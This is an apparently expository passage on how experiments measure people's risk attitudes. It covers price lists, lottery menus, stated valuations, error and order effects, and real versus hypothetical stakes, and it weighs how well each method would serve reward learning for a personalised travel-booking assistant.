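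In the top row, the risky option has an expected value of 48 cents and the safe one 1.64 dollars, so only an extreme risk seeker would take the risky option. In the bottom row, both options are certain, and anyone who understands the question prefers 3.85 dollars to 2.00. A consistent person therefore starts with the safe option, switches to the risky one at some lower row and chooses it in every row after that. The table shows the safe option's advantage in each row, first for a risk-neutral person and then for someone whose utility is the square root of the money.

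| Chance of the higher prize | Safe option's lead in expected value (dollars) | Safe option's lead in expected utility (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| 2/10 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 3/10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4/10 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 5/10 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| 6/10 | −0.51 | 0.05 |
| 7/10 | −0.85 | −0.10 |
| 8/10 | −1.18 | −0.25 |
| 9/10 | −1.52 | −0.40 |
| 10/10 | −1.85 | −0.55 |

The risk-neutral person makes four safe choices. The person with square-root utility makes six, giving up 18 cents of expected value in the fifth row and 51 cents in the sixth.

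Holt and Laury infer a range for $\rho$ from the number of safe choices a person actually makes. Someone who makes four safe choices preferred the safe option at 4/10 and the risky one at 5/10. With the power utility function, only values of $\rho$ between −0.15 and 0.15 produce that pattern. Square-root utility corresponds to $\rho = 0.5$, which falls in the range for six safe choices.

The next table gives the full conversion and the share of Holt and Laury's participants in each group when they played for these small sums. For each range of $\rho$, the third column shows what an even chance of 100 or 10 dollars would be worth to the person if the same $\rho$ held for larger amounts.

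| Safe choices | Range of $\rho$ | Worth of an even chance of 100 or 10 dollars | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | over 70 dollars | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 64 to 70 | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 58 to 64 | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 52 to 58 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 46 to 52 | 26% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 39 to 46 | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 32 to 39 | 13% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 25 to 32 | 3% |
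| 9–10 | above 1.37 | under 25 | 1% |

Most people fall within four neighbouring rows, so a single misplaced answer moves someone past a quarter of the other participants. The money column also depends on $\rho$ staying constant as the stakes grow, but it changed when Holt and Laury multiplied the real prizes by 20, and the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0.

The task needs only ten answers, and seeing all the rows together lets people correct themselves. Holt and Laury noticed that participants often filled in the easy rows at the top and bottom first, then crossed out and changed answers near the row where they switched options. Still, 28 of 212 people in the first round answered inconsistently, going back to the safe option after choosing the risky one. Holt and Laury therefore scored people by their total number of safe choices, which works even if someone switches more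 than once.

### Pairs, menus and stated values

With random lottery pairs, the person sees one pair of lotteries at a time, in no particular order. Each pair has its own threshold value of $\rho$. The threshold is 0.64 for the earlier choice between a sure 40 dollars and an even chance of 100 or 10, and 0.43 if the sure amount is 45 dollars. Someone who takes the sure 45 dollars but turns down the sure 40 must therefore have a $\rho$ between 0.43 and 0.64.

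Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the developer fits $\rho$ and the size of the errors together, using the same methods as for reward models. The estimate is more precise with more pairs, and with more pairs whose thresholds are near the person's own $\rho$. This format suits reward learning because it allows any mix of outcomes and probabilities, but the person has to evaluate a new pair each time and cannot see how the questions relate.

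Ordered lottery selection needs only one answer, the person's pick from a menu of lotteries ordered by risk. The menu might offer a sure 16 dollars, then even chances of 24 or 12, 32 or 8, 40 or 4, and 48 or nothing. Each step raises the expected value by 2 dollars and also increases the risk. Comparing neighbouring lotteries gives the values of $\rho$ at which the preferred choice changes. People with a $\rho$ above 2 take the sure amount, and the thresholds for the later steps are 0.67, 0.38 and 0.20.

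Everyone with a $\rho$ below 0.20 picks the last lottery, whether they are slightly risk averse, risk neutral or fond of gambling. An assistant that relied on this menu therefore could not tell a traveller who is indifferent to risk from one who enjoys it. In the lecture slides *Eliciting risk attitudes*, Crosetto (2025) considers such a menu easier than the Holt–Laury list but notes that it handles risk lovers poorly and is limited to 50–50 lotteries.

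In direct valuation, the person states their certainty equivalent for a lottery, and the developer solves for the $\rho$ that produces it. This gives a single number rather than a range, but the estimate is less precise than it looks. For an even chance of 100 or 10 dollars, an answer of 45 dollars implies a $\rho$ of 0.43 and one of 50 dollars implies 0.22, so rounding 45 up to 50 roughly halves the estimated risk aversion.

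Naming a value is also an unfamiliar task, and the method of paying people so that they answer honestly takes some explaining. In a procedure devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, the person names the lowest price at which they would sell the lottery, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the named one, the person sells at the drawn price. If not, they play the lottery. Exaggerating doesn't help, because someone who values the lottery at 40 dollars but names 50 will have to keep it when the drawn price is 45.

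A person can name the sure amount, the prize or the probability that would make two options equally good. A price list can elicit any of these values, because the value the person would have named lies between those in the rows just before and just after they switch options.

### How mistakes move the estimate

Someone who fills in the Holt–Laury list by flipping a coin for each row will make five safe choices on average, which counts as mild risk aversion in the scoring table. Their answers contain no information about their attitude to risk, yet they look slightly more cautious than a risk-neutral person who makes no mistakes.

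People who are only sometimes careless end up partway there. Andersson, Tyran and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, use a simple model in which a person answers each row at random with probability $e$ and otherwise picks the option they prefer. Take someone who would make $n$ safe choices out of ten without errors. They choose the safe option with probability $1 - e/2$ in the $n$ rows where they prefer it, and with probability $e/2$ in the rest. Their expected number of safe choices is therefore

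$$n\left(1 - \frac{e}{2}\right) + (10 - n)\frac{e}{2} = n + e(5 - n)$$

Errors thus pull every count towards five. If $e$ is 0.2, a risk-neutral person averages 4.2 safe choices on the Holt–Laury list, and a very cautious person who should make eight averages 7.4. The cautious person's average falls because they can slip towards risk in eight rows and towards safety in only two.

The risk attitude implied by five safe choices depends on the list. Andersson and colleagues wrote two lists of 50–50 lotteries. In one, the safe lottery paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns, and the risky one paid 5 or an amount that rose from 60 to 220 down the list. A risk-neutral person switches to the risky lottery after two safe choices. In the other list, the safe lottery paid 25 or 45 crowns and the risky prizes rose more slowly, so a risk-neutral person switches after five safe choices.

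Someone with a $\rho$ of 0.3 who makes no errors makes three safe choices on the early-switching list and seven on the late-switching one. With $e = 0.2$, the averages become 3.4 and 6.6, so the same tendency to make errors makes this person look more risk averse on the first list and less risk averse on the second.

Andersson and colleagues tested this on a broad sample of Danish adults, who answered online for real money and also took a 20-item test of abstract reasoning. People with low scores made more safe choices on the early-switching list and fewer on the late-switching list. Among the 793 people in the analysis who completed both, the correlation between test scores and safe choices was −0.12 on the first list and +0.10 on the second. Both correlations are weak, but if ability were really linked to caution, the correlation would have the same sign on both lists. When Andersson and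 colleagues fitted a model that let the amount of error vary with test scores, the scores were still linked to error but no longer to risk aversion.

A developer who used only the early-switching list would therefore give distracted users an assistant that is too timid, while using only the late-switching list would make it too bold. Adding more users wouldn't fix either problem, because the errors don't cancel out.

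How strong the pull is depends on where people slip. Holt and Laury's error model, like Bradley–Terry, makes slips likelier when the two options are close in value. It sets the probability of the safe choice at

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{U_S^{1/\mu}}{U_S^{1/\mu} + U_R^{1/\mu}}$$

where $U_S$ and $U_R$ are the expected utilities of the safe and risky options and $\mu$ is the amount of noise. With $\mu = 0.1$, a risk-neutral person picks the wrong option 28 percent of the time in both the fourth and the fifth row, but almost never in the first or the last. The slips on either side of the switch nearly cancel, and the average is 4.09 safe choices instead of 4. Holt and Laury did find that most inconsistent people had a clear dividing point with few stray answers on each side. The pull to the middle is therefore a serious concern mainly for people who aren't paying attention at all, and a company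 that puts a questionnaire in front of its customers should expect some of those.

Random answers also average out to the middle in the other formats. On the five-lottery menu, random picks average out at the third lottery, an even chance of 32 or 8 dollars. Someone who names random values between 10 and 100 dollars for the gamble above will average 55 dollars, the gamble's expected value. The table shows the attitude that a developer would infer from random answers.

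| Task | Average random answer | Apparent $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Holt–Laury list | 5 safe choices | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| Danish list, early switch | 5 safe choices | 0.44 to 0.53 |
| Danish list, late switch | 5 safe choices | 0 to 0.16 |
| Five-lottery menu | third lottery | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| Stated value of a gamble | 55 dollars | 0 |

When the pairs are separate, the result depends on which pairs the developer includes. Someone who answers at random chooses the safe option half the time, and so does an attentive person whose $\rho$ is at the median of the pairs' thresholds.

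Several answers from the same person make it possible to detect error. Switching back and forth in a list is a sign of error, and so is choosing 2.00 dollars over 3.85 in Holt and Laury's last row. The menu offers no such check because, as Andersson and colleagues point out, a task with a single decision gives no way to estimate the error in it. A questionnaire that allows only one switch would also hide errors, since a person who picks the switching row at random then looks consistent.

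### The same choice in different settings

Even attentive people may answer differently when the format changes. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018) offered online workers a sure 3 dollars or an 80 percent chance of 4 dollars. The gamble was chosen by 23 percent of those who saw this choice on its own and 45 percent of those who saw it as one row of a list. When the choice was between a 50 percent chance of 3 dollars and a 40 percent chance of 4 dollars, 30 percent chose the riskier option on its own and 38 percent chose it in a list, a difference that was not statistically significant. The list seems to matter most when one option is certain.

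Freeman and colleagues suspected that the payment scheme affected people's choices. If only one randomly drawn row determines the payment, taking the sure 3 dollars in one row doesn't guarantee 3 dollars from the experiment. People who are especially fond of certainty would then have less reason to choose the sure option.

Freeman and Mayraz (2018), in *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking*, found that the payment scheme accounts for only a small part of the effect, so hypothetical questionnaires may show it too, even though they have no payment scheme. They recruited 1,560 online workers and focused on the choice between a sure $1.00 and an 85 percent chance of $1.40. When this choice appeared on its own, 23 percent took the gamble, compared with 41 percent when it appeared in a seven-row list with random payment. Another group saw the full list but knew in advance that only the 85 percent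 row would count. They faced the same incentives as people who saw the single choice, yet 35 percent gambled.

The order in which people answered seems to have mattered too. Nearly a quarter of the group who knew which row would count went straight to it, and they were about as cautious as people who saw only that row. Those who started at the top of the list gambled about as often as people in the ordinary list condition. Because people chose where to start, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

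Freeman and Mayraz suggest that people are unsure of their preferences and choose cautiously until they have worked them out, and that a series of related choices helps them do so. On this view, the list better measures what a person would want on reflection. Anyone with a $\rho$ above about 0.52 would prefer a sure dollar to this gamble, and a developer would put 77 percent of people above that value using single choices but 59 percent using lists. A traveller who fills in a list might also authorise risks that they would turn down if the assistant asked about one booking at a time.

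Different tasks also give different averages. Crosetto's slides include estimates from an experiment he ran with Antonio Filippin, in which men's $\rho$ was 0.57 on the Holt–Laury list, 0.31 on a pick-one menu, and −0.13 (risk seeking) on a balloon-pumping game. Women were significantly more risk averse than men on the menu, where their estimate was 0.57, but the difference on the Holt–Laury list was small and not significant. In *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently*, a differently designed price list produced higher estimates than Holt and Laury's.

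Crosetto simulated 100,000 agents with known attitudes to risk and had them play four tasks, in some runs with random errors, to see how much of the differences between tasks comes from the tasks' mechanics. The mechanics accounted for some of the differences, but not all.

### Buying, selling and choosing

When people value a lottery directly, the wording of the question can reverse their apparent attitude to risk. Holt and Laury describe earlier experiments in which people put a high price on a lottery they owned and a low price on one they didn't. Suppose someone would pay at most 40 dollars for an even chance of 100 or 10 dollars, but wouldn't sell it for less than 60 if they already owned it. The buying price implies a $\rho$ of 0.64, and the selling price implies −0.25. People therefore look risk averse as buyers and risk neutral or risk seeking as sellers. Demanding a high price to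 give up a gamble shows a liking for it, although Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the gap as running the other way. Holt and Laury avoided the problem by asking people to make choices instead of stating prices.

People's choices and valuations also seem to disagree. In experiments going back to 1971, people compare a high chance of a moderate prize with a low chance of a large one. Many choose the safer bet, then put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Some researchers have concluded that people don't have stable attitudes to risk and instead form them in response to each question. If so, an assistant would have no stable attitude to learn.

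*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In the paper's model, a person has one stable value for a lottery, and both choices and valuations reflect it with random error. If the errors differ in size, the two methods will disagree even though the person's attitude never changes.

Suppose a lottery is worth 40 dollars to someone, and errors have a standard deviation of 20 dollars in choices and 10 dollars in valuations. This person chooses a sure 30 dollars over the lottery 31 percent of the time but values the lottery at less than 30 dollars only 16 percent of the time, so they look more risk averse in choices. If the sure amount is 45 dollars, they choose it 60 percent of the time and value the lottery at less than that 69 percent of the time, so they look less risk averse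 in choices. The noisier method always gives a percentage closer to 50. A fairer test of whether the methods agree is whether both percentages fall on the same side of 50, although for a whole population this also requires assumptions about how attitudes and errors vary.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments and 424 more recent ones. Only 20 percent of the earlier experiments and 12 percent of the recent ones were statistically inconsistent with stable preferences. The usual standard had seemed to support the old conclusion, because people picked the safer option more often in choices than in valuations in 72 percent of the earlier experiments and 80 percent of the recent ones. The selection of questions may explain part of that pattern. In about 70 percent of the recent observations, the terms of the safe option were worse than people's average valuation,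 and under such terms noisier choices would make people look too cautious.

This test allows half of all possible combinations of percentages, so passing it is not strong evidence of stability. The recent experiments also recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which made a stricter test possible. Assuming that attitudes and errors follow normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that average attitudes were the same in choices and valuations for roughly 80 percent of 84 groups of questions. Choices showed more risk aversion in about half of the groups, and valuations showed more in the other half.

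The differences between choices and valuations varied with the type of question. Choices tended to show more risk aversion than valuations when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome lottery, but less with three-outcome lotteries. There was no consistent difference when people compared two risky lotteries. A developer therefore can't use a single correction to convert choices into valuations. The rejections could also have occurred because the statistical assumptions failed, since a normal distribution is symmetric around its average and the valuations were not.

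The same analysis found that choices were about twice as variable as valuations, measured by standard deviation. If preferences are stable and that ratio reflects the errors alone, one valuation contains as much information as about six choices, even if every choice is set exactly at the person's point of indifference. The true ratio of errors would be higher, because the measured spread includes real differences between people, which are the same for both methods. However, people gave these valuations by working through price lists, so each one took more effort than a single choice. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both, since a developer with only one kind of answer cannot tell when the two conflict.

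## Do people choose differently when nothing is at stake?

Most of the experiments behind these formats paid people for at least one of their answers. An assistant that asks about imaginary tickets wouldn't pay for any answers, so its developer needs to know whether people take the same risks with imaginary money as with real money. Psychologists and economists have long disagreed about this.

### Why economists pay for answers

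Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory largely on hypothetical questions and defended the method in their 1979 paper. They argued that paid experiments use contrived gambles for small sums and repeat very similar problems many times, so the results may not carry over to other risks. Hypothetical questions can involve sums that no laboratory could afford. According to Holt and Laury, the method's main assumption is that people can usually tell what they would do if the choice were real. Kahneman and Tversky also assumed that people have little reason to hide their preferences.

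By the end of the 1950s, most experimental economists paid their participants. They worried that imaginary stakes would change the average answer, and that people with nothing to gain would answer carelessly. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, traces the practice to a critique of hypothetical choices that Wallis and Friedman published in 1942.

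Experiments on many kinds of task give some evidence that people choose differently when nothing is at stake. Fitzgerald counts 36 studies comparing real and imaginary stakes in a 1999 review. In 26 of them, the typical answer changed on at least one measure. People especially overstate what they would pay for public goods, such as environmental protection. Estimates of the overstatement range from 35 to 200 percent.

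Choices between gambles may be different, since no answer makes the chooser look generous. *To pay or not to pay* (Brañas-Garza, Estepa-Mohedano and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same 1999 review found payment had little effect on these choices.

### Larger prizes, real and imaginary

Holt and Laury tested Kahneman and Tversky's assumption with their ten-row list, on which more safe choices mean more caution. In the sessions shown below, each person completed the list for small real prizes, then for much larger imaginary prizes, then for those larger prizes in cash. At the highest level, the safe option paid $180 or $144 and the risky one paid $346.50 or $9. People had to give up their earnings from the first round before playing for the larger cash prizes, and nobody refused.

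| Larger prizes | People | Safe choices, small real prizes | Safe choices, larger imaginary prizes | Safe choices, larger real prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times the small ones | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Multiplying the imaginary prizes by 90 did not change the average number of safe choices, but multiplying the real prizes by 90 raised it by almost two. Six of the 18 people offered the largest real prizes chose the safe option in every row but the last. In the ninth row, they gave up about 136 dollars of expected value to avoid a 10 percent chance of getting only 9 dollars.

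Answers about imaginary prizes were also slightly more erratic. Between 8 and 10 percent of people returned to the safe option after choosing the risky one, compared with about 5.5 percent in the two largest cash rounds. One person chose a guaranteed 40 imaginary dollars over a guaranteed 77. Holt and Laury concluded that people cannot imagine how they would act when a lot of money is at stake, and typically underestimate how far they would avoid risk.

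But the design was flawed, because the large cash prizes always came after the small ones, and people may answer a list differently the second time, whatever the prizes. In a comment on Holt and Laury's paper, Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) measured this order effect with 178 students in South Carolina, using only real prizes. One group of 123 completed the list for small prizes and then for prizes ten times as large, while the other 55 students completed it only for the larger prizes.

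The average $\rho$ was 0.37 for the small prizes. For the larger prizes, it was 0.57 among people who saw only those and 0.74 among people who had already done the small-prize list. At these values of $\rho$, an even chance of 100 or 10 dollars would be worth about 46, 42 and 37 dollars respectively. Nearly half of the apparent effect of larger stakes therefore came from the order of the tasks. Harrison and colleagues did not test imaginary prizes, but order could also have affected Holt and Laury's comparison of imaginary and real prizes, because their participants always saw the large imaginary prizes before the large real ones.

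Holt and Laury replied with new data from the University of Virginia, including four groups of 36 to 48 students who each completed the list only once. With real money, these students made an average of 5.7 safe choices for small prizes and 6.7 for prizes 20 times as large. With imaginary money, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7. Only the increase with real money was statistically significant. Because each student completed the list only once, the order of the tasks cannot explain the whole difference between real and imaginary money. There was almost no difference between the two when the prizes were small.

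### Experiments that found little difference

An online experiment in April and May 2020 compared paid and unpaid choices among 821 clients of a German bank, 244 professional investors and 415 students at the University of Innsbruck. Some participants received only a fixed fee, while others also received the outcome of one randomly drawn choice. Everyone completed four tasks: the Holt–Laury list, a menu of six coin-flip gambles, a series of choices that narrows down a certainty equivalent, and a game of deciding how much of a sum to invest in a risky project. In the Holt–Laury task, the investors' safe option paid 24.00 or 19.20 euros and their risky option paid 46.20 or 1.20. The students played for a quarter of those amounts.

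In 10 of the 12 comparisons (four tasks for each of three groups), payment made no significant difference to average risk-taking. The two exceptions were on the Holt–Laury list, where paid students and paid professionals were 0.27 standard deviations more cautious than their unpaid counterparts. Payment did not change how often people contradicted themselves on the list or how many dropped out. The result for the professionals is less conclusive, because a group of 244 was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

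Brañas-Garza and colleagues tested a shortened list in three countries. Its five rows gave a 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90 percent chance of the higher prize. The participants were about 180 students in Seville, 360 parents of young children in Kano, Nigeria, and 360 in Santa Rosa de Copán, Honduras. In each country, participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group was told in advance that everyone would be paid, another that one person in ten would be, and the third that nobody would be. The table gives the average number of safe choices out of five.

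| Place | Everyone paid | One in ten paid | Nobody paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 2.85 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| Nigeria | 3.08 | 2.86 | 3.09 |
| Honduras | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.14 |

A difference can be large without being statistically significant, so the team also tested whether the data could rule out a meaningful gap between full payment and no payment. In all three countries they could rule out a gap of one safe choice, the gap Holt and Laury had found for large prizes. In Spain and Nigeria they could also rule out a gap of half a safe choice.

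These results conflict with Holt and Laury's less than they seem. The top prize in Spain was 10 euros, and the Nigerian parents earned the equivalent of 33 US cents on average. Holt and Laury also found no gap at small stakes. The short list would also miss some differences among cautious people. It has no rows between 60 and 90 percent, so someone who would make six safe choices on the full list would get the same score as someone who would make eight.

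The middle column is relevant to a company that might pay a few customers chosen by raffle. In Spain, people with a one-in-ten chance of payment took more risks than people in the other two groups. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that people may have combined the lottery that decided who got paid with the one in the question. The effect did not appear clearly in Nigeria or Honduras.

Earlier field studies that the team reviews had mixed results. Rwandan adults had the same risk profiles in real and hypothetical choices. Women in Senegal said they would take more risk in hypothetical questions than they took for money. Tree planters in Canada showed the same attitudes at low and high stakes, but farmers in India became more cautious as the stakes rose. The studies differed in both tasks and populations, so it is hard to tell which explains the mixed results.

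### A month's income in Nairobi

A developer usually can't pay for real choices about large sums, so the practical question is whether imaginary choices about large sums or real choices about small ones are the closer substitute. In the working paper *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) compared both with real choices about large sums. They recruited 955 students in Nairobi, where incomes are low enough for a research budget to cover very large stakes.

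The choices came from a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It has two pairs of options, built around a sum $X$:

- In the first pair, the safer option is $X$ for certain. The riskier one gives an 89 percent chance of $X$, a 10 percent chance of $5X$ and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- In the second pair, the safer option is an 11 percent chance of $X$, and the riskier one is a 10 percent chance of $5X$. Both otherwise pay nothing.

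Someone who maximises expected utility must choose the safer option in both pairs or in neither. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, this person prefers the certain sum in the first pair when

$$u(X) > 0.89\,u(X) + 0.10\,u(5X)$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(X)$ from both sides leaves $0.11\,u(X) > 0.10\,u(5X)$, which is the condition for choosing the safer option in the second pair. Allais predicted that many people would nonetheless take the certain sum in the first pair and the bigger prize in the second.

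At low stakes, $X$ was 100 Kenyan shillings, or about 80 US cents. At high stakes, it was 10,000 shillings, the students' median monthly income, and the top prize was about 400 dollars. Students in the real-money groups made one choice and knew it would count, so they were sure to receive the certain sum if they chose it. Students in the hypothetical groups answered both pairs. The table gives the share who chose the safer option, and each percentage is based on about 160 students.

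| Stakes | First pair | Second pair | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| High, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |
| Low, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| Low, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |

The size of the stakes mattered more than whether they were real. In the first pair, hypothetical choices about large sums came within 8 percentage points of real choices about large sums, while real choices about small sums differed by 41 points. In the second pair, the differences were 15 and 27 points respectively. The students also spent about as long on large hypothetical sums as on large real ones (median times of 136 and 137 seconds), and less time on small real sums (118 seconds), which suggests that they took the hypothetical question seriously.

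Their predictions were still biased. At high stakes, students were less cautious when the stakes were imaginary than when they were real, though the difference was significant only in the second pair. At low stakes they were more cautious when the stakes were imaginary, significantly so in the first pair. Hypothetical answers therefore understated how much caution grows with the stakes. Raising the imaginary stakes produced about half as much change as raising the real ones in the first pair, and about a quarter as much in the second.

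In Holt and Laury's reply, the corresponding share was a tenth. This may be because one option in Allais's first pair is certain, whereas neither option on the Holt–Laury list is certain until the last row. In Allais's second pair, where neither option is certain, raising the imaginary stakes had no statistically significant effect. People may find it easier to imagine turning down a guaranteed month's income than weighing two uncertain prizes. The experiments also differed in country, stakes and format, so this is only a guess.

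The advantage of hypothetical high stakes is less certain when measured by the gap between the two pairs (last column), which would be zero if everyone maximised expected utility without errors. Gneezy and colleagues had planned to compare how well each substitute reproduced this gap. Hypothetical high stakes missed by 6.7 points and real low stakes by about 14, but the difference between these errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.533). The case for hypothetical high stakes therefore rests mainly on the shares of safe choices.

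The gap is also a problem for reward learning. Among students who answered both pairs for large imaginary sums, 38 percent chose the certain sum in the first pair and the bigger prize in the second, and another 7.5 percent did the reverse. A reward model that scores outcomes and averages the scores can't reproduce either pattern unless it treats a choice as a mistake. The model would learn a more cautious attitude to risk from questions with a sure option than from questions about long odds.

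Paying people more does not seem to solve this. The gap rose from 9.8 to 24.1 points when the real stakes rose, and random errors are an unlikely explanation because they pull both percentages towards 50. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed 83 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and found that the pattern was fragile and tended to appear when payoffs were large and hypothetical. In Nairobi it appeared with large real payoffs too. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students there on problems such as judging probabilities, and found that very high stakes made people take 40 percent longer but hardly improved their answers.

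Stake size had a similar effect in a representative sample of Dutch adults. About half departed from expected utility when Allais's prizes were imaginary millions, compared with 20 percent when the prizes were imaginary sums of 5 and 25 euros. Making those small prizes real raised the figure only to 26 percent.

### Equal averages and unequal effects

Several of these experiments compare average choices with and without payment. Fitzgerald argues that such comparisons can't show that hypothetical answers are safe to use for every purpose. They are enough for a researcher who only wants to know how cautious a population is. But most modern experiments measure a treatment effect, meaning how much a change in conditions alters behaviour, and payment can alter that effect without altering the average.

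Let $D$ be 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for everyone else, and let $S$ be 1 when the stakes are imaginary and 0 when they are real. Fitzgerald writes the outcome, leaving aside random variation, as

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 D S$$

The treatment effect is $\beta_1$ with real stakes and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ with imaginary ones, so imaginary stakes distort it by $\beta_3$. Comparing the averages under imaginary and real stakes instead measures $\beta_2 + \bar{D}\beta_3$, where $\bar{D}$ is the share of people who received the treatment. These two terms can cancel, so the averages can match even when imaginary stakes distort the treatment effect.

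In the Nairobi data, the effects of imaginary money at low and high stakes nearly cancel out. For Allais's first pair, with high stakes as the treatment, $\beta_2$ is 12.7 percentage points, because imaginary money made people more cautious at low stakes, and $\beta_3$ is −20.9. Half the students faced each stake level, so the average effect of imaginary money is 12.7 − 10.4, or about 2 points. Raising the stakes changed the share of people choosing the safer option by 41 points with real money but only 20 with imaginary money. Someone who pooled the two stake levels would miss this difference. They would find that 35 percent chose the safer option with real money and 38 percent with imaginary money, and might conclude that payment hardly matters.

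Fitzgerald re-analysed three earlier experiments, none of them about gambles, and found mismatches in both directions. In one, where people divided five euros between themselves and a stranger, imaginary money raised the average gift by 9 percentage points. It also changed the effect of describing the task as giving rather than taking, by an imprecisely estimated −9.5 points in an earlier draft, Fitzgerald (2024). In another, imaginary money made people 18 points more likely to buy yogurt but did not change the effect of a virtual-reality shop by a statistically significant amount. Imaginary money can therefore shift the average a lot while leaving a treatment effect roughly unchanged.

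The argument also applies to comparisons between groups, such as Fitzgerald's example of physicians and students. If imaginary money makes one group bolder to a greater extent than the other, the measured difference in their risk aversion could grow, shrink or reverse, whatever happens to the overall average.

### Whether the same person gives the same answer

This problem is most serious for a personalised assistant, which depends on differences between individuals. Suppose one traveller would make seven safe choices for real money and another would make three, but both make five when the money is imaginary. The average is five either way, so a study of averages would find no bias, but the assistant would treat the two travellers identically.

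A uniform bias would do little harm. If everyone made exactly one more safe choice for real money, the developer could add one to every score. To check whether the bias is uniform, researchers have to offer the same people both real and imaginary prizes. In Holt and Laury's reply, the three-country study and the Nairobi experiment, each person faced only one kind.

Holt and Laury's original experiment gave 93 people the same choices with hypothetical and real prizes, both at 20 times the baseline amounts. When the prizes were real, 44 people made more safe choices, 42 made the same number, and 7 made fewer. The average rose by about one, so the 44 must have added at least two safe choices each on average. Adding one to everyone's hypothetical count would therefore overestimate the real count for the 42 and underestimate it for many of the 44.

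Some of this variation is ordinary inconsistency. When people repeated the small-prize list at the end of the experiment, almost half made the same number of safe choices as at the start. Most of the others changed by one, about equally in each direction. A similar share of people kept the same score when the second round replaced imaginary prizes with real ones, but the changes were larger and nearly all towards caution. People completed the two lists one after the other, so remembering their first answers may also have made their second answers more similar.

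In a second test from the 2020 experiment, 213 of the Innsbruck students repeated all four tasks six months later under the other payment rule. Their average choices again did not differ significantly, and most students chose the same or similar options both times. The six-month gap reduced the role of memory, but it also gave students' circumstances time to change, so a student who answered differently might have done so for reasons unrelated to payment. The prizes were also small, and Holt and Laury's results suggest that hypothetical and paid choices differ mainly when prizes are large.

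The evidence about individuals is therefore weakest for expensive decisions, where a mistake by the assistant would matter most. The averages in these two experiments can't show whether the people who are most cautious about large imaginary sums are also the most cautious about large real ones.

### How far the objection holds

Clatterbuck and colleagues, relying on Holt and Laury, object that people are more cautious when the money is real and respond to higher stakes only then. The first claim holds up best for large sums. Large real prizes made people more cautious than large imaginary ones in both of Holt and Laury's experiments. They also did so among students in Nairobi, though more clearly in one pair than the other. For small sums, average answers are usually about the same with and without payment, though in Nairobi the hypothetical answers were more cautious. The second claim is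 too strong, because large imaginary sums made the Nairobi students more cautious when one option was certain.

The objection also describes the bias in hypothetical choices better than it justifies avoiding them. The natural remedy would be to pay customers for choices about a few dollars, but in Nairobi this reflected high-stakes behaviour less accurately than asking about large imaginary sums. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, but these involve no payment either.

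An assistant's questions differ from these experiments in two ways that may help. Participants who received a fixed fee knew that nothing depended on their answers, whereas the traveller knows that the assistant will use the answers to book real trips, and so has a reason to think carefully. The main results above also concern gains of money, whereas a traveller may see a delay as a loss. The economists Etchart-Vincent and l'Haridon found that payment affected choices between gains but not between losses.

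The most useful lesson for a developer is to ask about stakes of the size the assistant will handle. If the assistant will risk a 600-dollar fare, a question about an imaginary 600 dollars is likely to be more informative than a question with 6 real dollars at stake. The answers will probably still understate the traveller's caution, and no single correction would work for every booking, because the bias may disappear or reverse for small sums.

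## Can complexity and mental load pass for a risk attitude?

A question about an imaginary 600-dollar fare has realistic stakes but may still be hard to answer. To compare two tickets, a traveller has to combine four journey times with four probabilities, perhaps while standing in a queue. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that the answers reflect both how people feel about risk and how they cope with the task. Researchers have tested for this by comparing people of different abilities, by hurrying or distracting people while they choose, and by giving them tasks that look like gambles but carry no risk.

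### Ability and caution

If difficulty makes people look cautious, those who reason well should look bolder. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019) pooled 97 studies of gambles that involved only gains, with 90,723 participants. People with higher scores on tests of reasoning, numeracy or working memory were slightly less risk averse. The paper found no such link in 41 studies of gambles that mixed gains with losses, or in 12 studies of pure losses.

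The link for gains could reflect a real difference in attitudes. For instance, Lilleholt suggests that people with high scores are more likely to realise that avoiding risk over small sums makes little sense, or to see each small gamble as one of many in a lifetime.

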